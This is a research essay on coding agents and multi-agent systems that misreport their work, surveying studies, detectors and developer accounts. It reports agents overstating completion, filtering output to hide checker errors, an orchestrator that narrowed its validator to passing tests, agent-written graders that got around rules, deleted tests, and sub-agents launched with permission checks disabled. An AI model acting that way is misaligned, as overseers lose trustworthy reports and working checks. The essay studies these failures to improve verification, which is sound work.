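An end-state check would miss this mistake, because the sound may play whether or not the explanation is right. Comparing the delegated assessment with the final report would catch it. Both are ordinary text, so a judge model could look for findings that are tentative in the assessment but certain in the report, without needing the trace. This would show that the explanation was uncertain, but establishing the cause would take an experiment that replaces only the suspect component. The cause matters because a later agent might otherwise avoid a component that works and leave the real fault in place.

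Yang and colleagues found 25 claims that presented an unsupported cause as established, but they don't report how many began as another agent's tentative finding. r4210 shows that hedging can disappear between agents, a risk described in the UT Austin lecture slides, but not how often this happens. If each agent kept a finding's qualifier 80% of the time when passing it on (an invented figure), only about half of the qualifiers would survive three handovers.

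A report can keep a qualifier from being lost by separating established results from checks still to be done. In case r5260, a plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the real program. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung on the developer's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test, named the stand-in, and said that startup in the real program still had to be checked. They haven't tested whether reports like this lead to better decisions.

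Agents can also hedge too much. If training penalises only false claims, an agent can avoid the penalty by claiming very little, and the orchestrator then loses correct findings. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing evaluators on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one excessively cautious. The evaluator should give all three the same credit for the task but different scores for the report.

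### A random sample of reports

To find out how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or couldn't be classified, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but a missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful.

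Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim; 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The sample includes errors that the developers may never have noticed, because it doesn't depend on complaints. The count is still likely to miss some unfaithful claims, because a report counted as having none if the records couldn't settle whether its doubtful claims were faithful.

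A report counted in the 37.24% could still be useful. One gave a wrong count in an otherwise usable comparison of two directories. The sample gives a short session the same weight as a long one with many reports, and the researchers present the figure as a description of these reports, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues used what they had learned from the challenged claims to build FaithDetector, a checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the relevant part of the trace up to that point. It doesn't see the developer's reply or any later work. It then works like this:

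1. It picks out the claims in the report that can be checked.
2. It compares each one with the trace, using the categories as a guide. For a claim of completion, for example, it considers how much of the required work the records cover.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the passage from the report, the evidence and a reason.

The researchers compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. Both methods used the same report and trace. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages, which imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful.

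| | Plain prompt | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 59.71% (289 of 484) | 86.98% (421 of 484) |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 78.75% (289 of 367) | 90.93% (421 of 463) |
| False alarms on 1,872 faithful claims | 78 | 42 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught more of the false claims and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, and the plain prompt didn't.

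In one of FaithDetector's false alarms, an agent reported that running the install command of npm, a program that installs code packages, had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. The trace showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates this file. FaithDetector flagged the report because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. An orchestrator that rejected the report would discard good work. It could instead check whether the file was there.

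The comparison doesn't show how much the categories contributed, because FaithDetector also had a more detailed procedure. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output. The recall figure also covers only claims that they extracted and could confirm or refute from the records. A false claim that left no evidence in the trace was not among the 484, so missing it could not lower FaithDetector's recall.

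That dependence on the trace matters because an agent can influence what the trace contains. In case r6827, an agent ran Biome, a code checker, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error. A detector with this information about Biome can flag the line as inconclusive, but it can't recover the messages that the filter removed.

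In the 40-file job, FaithDetector would have a good chance of detecting that the sub-agent opened only 12 files. To catch the false count, it would have to recognise that searching for `parse_date(` misses renamed calls. It would also need the sub-agent's saved trace. Yang and colleagues suggest running such checks before an agent delivers its report, and they note that sub-agents' summaries raise the same problem, with no human reading them. They did not test FaithDetector on reports passed from a sub-agent to an orchestrator.

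### Complaints from developers

Yang and colleagues drew their initial 1,221 passages from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 20,574 sessions, including those from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Two people checked a sample of 200 episodes and found 93% to be genuine.

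In one of these episodes, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an address to the system and got an error, because the database lacked the necessary column.

The overall rate of problems per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of those problems that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share can rise even if agents don't misreport more often. Suppose developers complain 400 times in a month, 100 times about false reports and 300 times about other things. If better models cut the other complaints to 100, the share about false reports doubles from 25% to 50%, although their number hasn't changed.

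The increase in share may also partly reflect a change in the tools people used. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% with agents built into code editors, and more of the later sessions used the command line. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either.

These figures omit errors that nobody noticed and errors that a developer fixed without mentioning them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what else complaints leave out. They first collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding or running language models. A language model found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task badly, and these posts described 6,623 separate failures. Agents misreported their own actions in 10.3%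 of the failures and expressed unjustified confidence in 3.6%. One user discovered that an agent had not changed one of the 15 files it said it had changed.

The researchers then showed descriptions of such failures to 73 experienced users. Unjustified confidence was familiar to 13 of the 17 people asked about it, although it made up a small share of the Reddit complaints. Across all 23 types of failure, the frequency of Reddit complaints had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced the problem. Each type had only 14 to 17 raters, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a share of complaints as a rate of occurrence.

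Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to catch. If they are right, counts based on complaints miss a larger share of these failures than of obvious ones.

### Do agents check each other's results?

A widely cited list of failures in multi-agent systems comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Its October 2025 revision sorts the failures in 1,642 traces into 14 types. The traces came from benchmark tasks and older models, so the list is now more useful for its categories than for its figures. Three types concern checking:

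- The agents stopped too early (6.2% of the failures).
- They didn't verify the result, or verified only part of it (8.2%).
- They verified it incorrectly (9.1%).

Many of the systems had only a superficial verifier. Adding a check of the result against the overall goal raised one system's success by 15.6%. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking work as agents hand it over, notes that the percentages differ between versions of the list, so figures from different versions shouldn't be mixed.

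*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list to newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap is expected, since an agent can approve a wrong final answer only in a run that fails. More surprisingly, runs often succeeded despite a faulty check along the way.

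In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents had to work with each other, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but otherwise checks happened only where the procedure required them, as when a program compared two outputs and reported the difference. One lead agent cited "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" in its report without having opened any of the sites, which another agent had quoted to it.

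Some agents noticed a contradiction but did nothing about it. In one scenario, a reviewer marked a software package as malicious and told the team to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it. In another, a specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record in the designated place.

These scenarios were simulated, and the agents represented different people or organisations. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, so it often couldn't open the other's files. An orchestrator that shares files with its sub-agents has more opportunity to check their claims. Shekkizhar and colleagues also relied on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks. They make no claim about how often each failure occurs.

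### What each percentage counts

The percentages in these studies are shares of different things:

| Source | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, challenged claims | 69.3% overstated success | 339 claims that a developer challenged and the agent admitted or corrected |
| Yang and colleagues, random sample | 37.24% had an unfaithful claim | 435 reports, one per session |
| Yang and colleagues, claims in that sample | About 20.5% unfaithful | 2,356 claims that the records could settle |
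| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% misreported actions | 6,623 failures described on Reddit |
| Cemri and colleagues | 9.1% incorrect verification | Failures found in benchmark traces |
| *Think Locally, Explain Globally* | 66% incorrect verification | Failed traces with Gemini-3-Flash |

The second and third rows describe almost the same reports. The share of reports is higher than the share of claims because a report typically contains several claims and counts as unfaithful if any one of them is. The last two rows use the same definition of incorrect verification, but 9.1% is its share of all failures, while 66% is the share of failed runs in which it appeared at least once. Neither difference shows that agents became more or less reliable.

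The 22.58% can't be compared with the 37.24% either. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which came from at most 18% of the sessions. That 18% doesn't show that false reports are half as common as the random sample suggests, because the count includes only episodes that a developer objected to.

These studies don't measure the share of sub-agents' replies that contain a false claim, which is the figure an orchestrator needs. Most of the reports from real use went from an agent to a person, and Tang and colleagues merged each sub-agent's output into the turn of the agent that had called it. It also matters who reads the report. The developer in case r6748 read "Done", checked the pull request and saw that it still had conflicts, but an orchestrator might not have checked.

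## Reports from developers who built multi-agent systems

Developers of multi-agent systems can't rely on a person to check every sub-agent's report that a task is done, because some of these systems run for days. Several teams have published accounts of the checks they added and the problems that led to them.

One documented case can show that a problem occurs or that a design is workable, but not how often, because developers rarely count failures, often run each job only once, and may never publish the attempts they gave up on. Comparing two teams' accounts is also risky, since their tasks, models and checks all differ.

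Developers usually start with only the reliability features in their orchestration framework. *Agent Mesh* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, lists three: a retry when a step raises an exception, a limit on the number of steps, and a timeout. A false reply triggers none of these, so developers have to add any check on its content themselves.

### What a worker reports and what is true

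Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account of their system, Reboot, in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. Reboot translates C programs into safe Rust, a form of Rust that rules out the memory errors common in C. The team tested it on six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, such as JavaScript.

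Reboot first removes features from the C program, one or a few at a time, until almost nothing is left. The smallest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can only print fixed text. Sub-agents translate that version and then restore the features in steps, each of which ends with a complete program and its own tests. In each translation step, an orchestrator directs four sub-agents: a translator, a validator, a code reviewer and one that cleans up the files. All of them run Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

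After each attempt, the translator reports one of five statuses, which may not match what it has achieved. The table shows how Reboot responds. "Escalate" means asking for outside help, ultimately from a person.

| The worker reports | If that is true | If it is false | If it repeats the report without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Suggest a next step | Suggest a next step | Suggest a next step or escalate |
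| More work needed | Let it continue | Suggest a next step, because the attempts achieve nothing | Suggest a next step or escalate |
| Done | Confirm by validation, then proceed | Reject after validation and suggest a next step | Escalate |
| Infeasible | Escalate | Escalate | Not a separate case |
| Error (a crash, a hang or malformed output) | Resume, restart or escalate | Not a separate case | Not a separate case |

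Reboot responds to "blocked" or "infeasible" the same way whether the report is true or false, so it doesn't need to check. A false "infeasible" wastes a few minutes of a person's time, but a false "done" could leave faulty work in the finished program. The system therefore has to examine the work itself when a sub-agent reports "done".

### False completion, loops and crashes

The validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as skipped tests or return values that the translator has hard-coded. The code reviewer checks that no unsafe code remains and double-checks the validator's results. In one step of translating picoc, an interpreter for a subset of C, the validator noticed that the test script had left out a test, so a full pass would not have covered every test.

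The orchestrator judges progress from the history of reports. While the translator was adding regular expressions to mujs, its code passed 122 of 168 tests, then 129, 143 and 150. Each time, the translator reported that more work was needed, and the orchestrator let it continue. When the code passed all 168, the translator reported "done" and the validator agreed, but the code reviewer found 11 compiler warnings and the orchestrator sent the work back.

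The orchestrator escalates after several rounds without progress, typically five to ten. In another step of the picoc job, the translator reported that removing the unsafe code was infeasible. The user disagreed and suggested another approach. The translator then repeatedly reported "done" even though the validator kept pointing out unsafe code, until the orchestrator recognised the loop and asked for help.

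After a crash, a hang or malformed output, the orchestrator resumes or restarts the sub-agent. The system saves the files after every agent's step, so it can recover an earlier version if an agent damages them. An ordinary program also enforces the order of the work and rejects any attempt to start the cleanup before the code review. The logs are outside the agents' containers, so the agents can't alter them.

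### The questions that reached a person

Across the six translations, orchestrators escalated 125 times. Another agent, acting for the user, resolved 96 of these, including output in the wrong format and temporary service errors. The other 29 went to one of the researchers, who answered each in about five minutes without writing any code:

- 10 clarified the task, for example that success meant passing every test.
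- 7 clarified the procedure, for example that the orchestrator could keep going as long as it made progress.
- 6 corrected an agent that had gone off track.
- 3 decided a question of design.
- 3 dealt with timeouts or token limits.

More than half of the questions were therefore about what the system should count as success or how it should proceed, not about broken code. Wang and colleagues think better instructions could have prevented many of them. In one of the six corrections, the validator was at fault because it had removed 21 tests from the mujs suite instead of updating them. Counting the tests before and after each step would catch this without relying on a model's judgment.

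### Perfect scores and unseen tests

Every translation passed all the tests Reboot had used during the work. The researchers then ran a second set of tests that the agents had never seen.

| Program | Lines of C | Provided tests passed | Unseen tests passed | Questions to a person | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) | 8 | 46 hours | $950 |
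| awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) | 1 | 36 hours | $714 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) | 1 | 28 hours | $463 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) | 4 | 45 hours | $958 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) | 4 | 46 hours | $971 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) | 11 | 90 hours | $1,782 |

Together, the translations failed 276 of the 1,096 unseen tests, or about a quarter. The agents had kept working until the provided tests passed, so a perfect score on those tests was not an independent measure of quality.

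Wang and colleagues also translated mujs in one go, without removing and restoring features. This version and the step-by-step translation both passed all 187 provided tests. The team then ran the official JavaScript conformance tests that the original C program passes. The step-by-step translation passed 83.9% of them and the one-go translation only 35.9%, after small fixes to the test setup.

These percentages could change with another run, because the researchers translated each program only once with the full system. They also wrote the unseen tests themselves, though before looking at the translations.

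### Why translation is easy to check

To create a new test, the researchers could write an input, run it through the old C program and record the output as the expected result. They didn't have to work out the right answer themselves, so they could add tests for as long as they had time. They also chose standalone programs without complicated external dependencies.

Removing `parse_date` has some of the same advantage, since the program should behave the same afterwards.

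Formal mathematics also suits this kind of checking. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that rewrite mathematics in a form that software can check. The orchestrator assigned separate groups of files to three to five sub-agents at a time, merged their changes, and validated the result with a full build, though it had not been instructed to work this way. A build tests the combined work regardless of what the sub-agents say about it. But it can't establish that a formal statement means the same as the theorem in the original text, so someone still has to compare the two.

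### An orchestrator that weakened the check

Reboot's design assumes that the orchestrator and the validator are reliable. This assumption failed when Wang and colleagues tried to translate pocketpy, the largest program, in one go.

In the first attempt, the translator produced a program that called the original C version. The system caught this, but the orchestrator later gave up on the task as too complex. The researchers removed the option to give up and tried again. This time the orchestrator instructed the validator and the code reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. The system ran the whole process again under a fresh orchestrator as a double check, and the same thing happened. The resulting program passed 50 of the 83 provided tests.

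The program that enforces the order of work didn't flag a problem, because validation and review took place in the right order. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the orchestrator had kept to its coordination contract but reduced the verification contract to a formality.

Wang and colleagues conclude that orchestrators become unreliable when the task is too hard, and that smaller steps prevent this. Two failed attempts on one program are weak evidence for that explanation, but they show that an orchestrator can undermine a check through the instructions it gives. A more direct safeguard would be to set the list of tests in advance and have an ordinary program run all of them. That program would have reported 50 out of 83, regardless of what the orchestrator told the validator to examine.

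### Claims that an orchestrator passes on

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested the model can "relay claims from subagents to users ...".

The passage comes from a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal discussions and asked it to look for errors and omissions in a draft of the card's alignment section. Mythos 5 noted that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it orchestrates other agents, and recommended that Anthropic acknowledge how little its automated tests covered such settings. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to include multi-agent settings in future assessments. The passage gives no rate and doesn't describe the measurements, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

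In another test in the card, researchers gave Opus 5 flawed data, or code that handled data badly, and it identified the problem every time. This result may not carry over to false claims in a sub-agent's reply, because the flaws in the test were obvious and the model could inspect the material that contained them.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found few answers that misrepresented how the model had reached them. Cases at least as serious as the published example made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. The overclaiming rates in OverclaimBench are much higher, but the findings are compatible because those rates come from reports on large reviews that the agent had left incomplete, while the monitoring covers responses of all kinds.

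The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports fewer false claims of completion than with previous models, and very rare cases in which the model launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. The summary gives no figure for claims relayed from sub-agents, which are a separate problem.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's current advice to developers includes dropping verification instructions written for earlier models, because these make Opus 5 verify too much. Pilot users had also noticed the model rechecking answers it had already verified. This advice is about prompts and is not a reason to remove a check that a separate program runs. A model can also recheck its own reasoning many times without opening a file that a sub-agent has described.

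*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers recorded coding sessions in which a parent agent could delegate work, and they told the parent to verify the details in a sub-agent's report that its own work depended on. They don't report how often the parent did so.

The developers' recordings also don't show how many of those reports were true, because the developers labelled each sub-agent's session by whether the parent's final code passed its tests. Of 2,133 sessions, 1,349 came from jobs that passed. If a sub-agent reports three uses and the parent checks and finds seven, the job may still pass, and the false report then counts as a success. A correct report counts as a failure if the parent later makes a mistake that causes the tests to fail.

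### Files instead of summaries

Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system describes two ways to preserve evidence between agents. Sub-agents can save their work to files and pass the orchestrator a reference, so the orchestrator doesn't have to copy or summarise the work. A separate agent reads the finished report and the source documents to decide where citations belong.

In the 40-file job, a sub-agent could save a file with its search commands and a note that it couldn't open `legacy/`. The next agent could then read both even if the orchestrator's summary left them out, but saving a wrong count to the file wouldn't correct it.

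Because the citation step comes after the orchestrator has written its report, it can cover claims that no sub-agent made. It looks for support in documents that the agents have already collected. If those documents all repeat the same error, it will find a citation for a false statement.

These accounts date from the time of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic didn't publish an experiment that tests either measure on its own. They are still useful as examples of a workable design.

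### Graders that didn't run the tests

The developers of *K2-Horizon* also needed many programming tasks to train their models. An agent prepared each task from a real change to a public project and wrote the grader, a script that checks whether another agent has solved the task.

The developers accepted a grader only if it failed on the original code and passed after they applied the known fix. This rule excludes scripts that always pass, but the developers found it "deceptively easy" to meet because a grader can tell the two versions apart without testing anything. For example, if the fix adds a function called `retry_upload`, a grader that only searches for that name fails before the fix and passes after it, but it would also pass an empty function with the same name.

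The developers added fixed rules to catch graders that took shortcuts, such as checking only that certain files existed or ignoring test failures. Agents got around these rules with custom commands. The developers then had a judge model read each grader and its execution record to confirm that the grader ran real tests and that its verdict depended on their results.

About 64,000 tasks passed validation, and the developers used 38,000 of them for training. They describe the shortcut as frequent in early runs but give no count, so it is unclear how common it was or how many bad graders the judge missed.

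For a set of science tasks, the developers tested the graders more thoroughly by submitting answers that were empty, wrong, malformed, cut short or only partly correct, and requiring each to score zero. They also found that some graders tested so few cases that a table of 25 memorised answers earned full marks.

The opposite error also occurred when the reference solution and the grader contained the same mistake, so the grader sometimes accepted the reference and rejected every correct answer. Such a task looks very hard because no agent can pass it. The developers added a separate check that substituted the expected answer back into the original problem. They also kept the reference solution and the grader from sharing the code that worked out the answer.

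### Testing a check by making it fail

The same procedure works for an orchestrator's acceptance test. Before relying on a check, a developer can confirm that it rejects results known to be bad and accepts one known to be good. For the `parse_date` search, the developer could submit five reports:

- an empty list of uses
- the three direct calls, without the four renamed ones
- all seven uses, but with one line number changed to an unrelated line
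- three uses of `parse_datetime`
- the seven correct uses

The check should reject the first four reports and accept the last, which is correct. Without the correct report, a check that rejects everything would look perfect. The Python check described earlier, which looks for the function's name on each reported line, accepts even the empty list, because an empty list has no lines to inspect.

If the planning model writes the bad reports but doesn't account for renamed imports, it won't include a report that omits them. A person, a different model or a record of past mistakes is more likely to supply that case.

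Passing a few such tests shows only that the check can reject a bad report. A check that misses 13.9% of real bad reports would still reject all 20 in a random sample of 20 one time in 20. With a sample of 60, a check that misses 4.9% would reject them all equally often. Bad reports that a developer invents are usually more obvious than real ones, so the true miss rate may be higher.

A check can also stop working later. Reboot's validator rejected plenty of bad work on the other programs, but on pocketpy the orchestrator told it to look only at tests that passed. Developers can watch for this by occasionally sending a known bad result through the running system, as long as the orchestrator can't distinguish it from an ordinary one.
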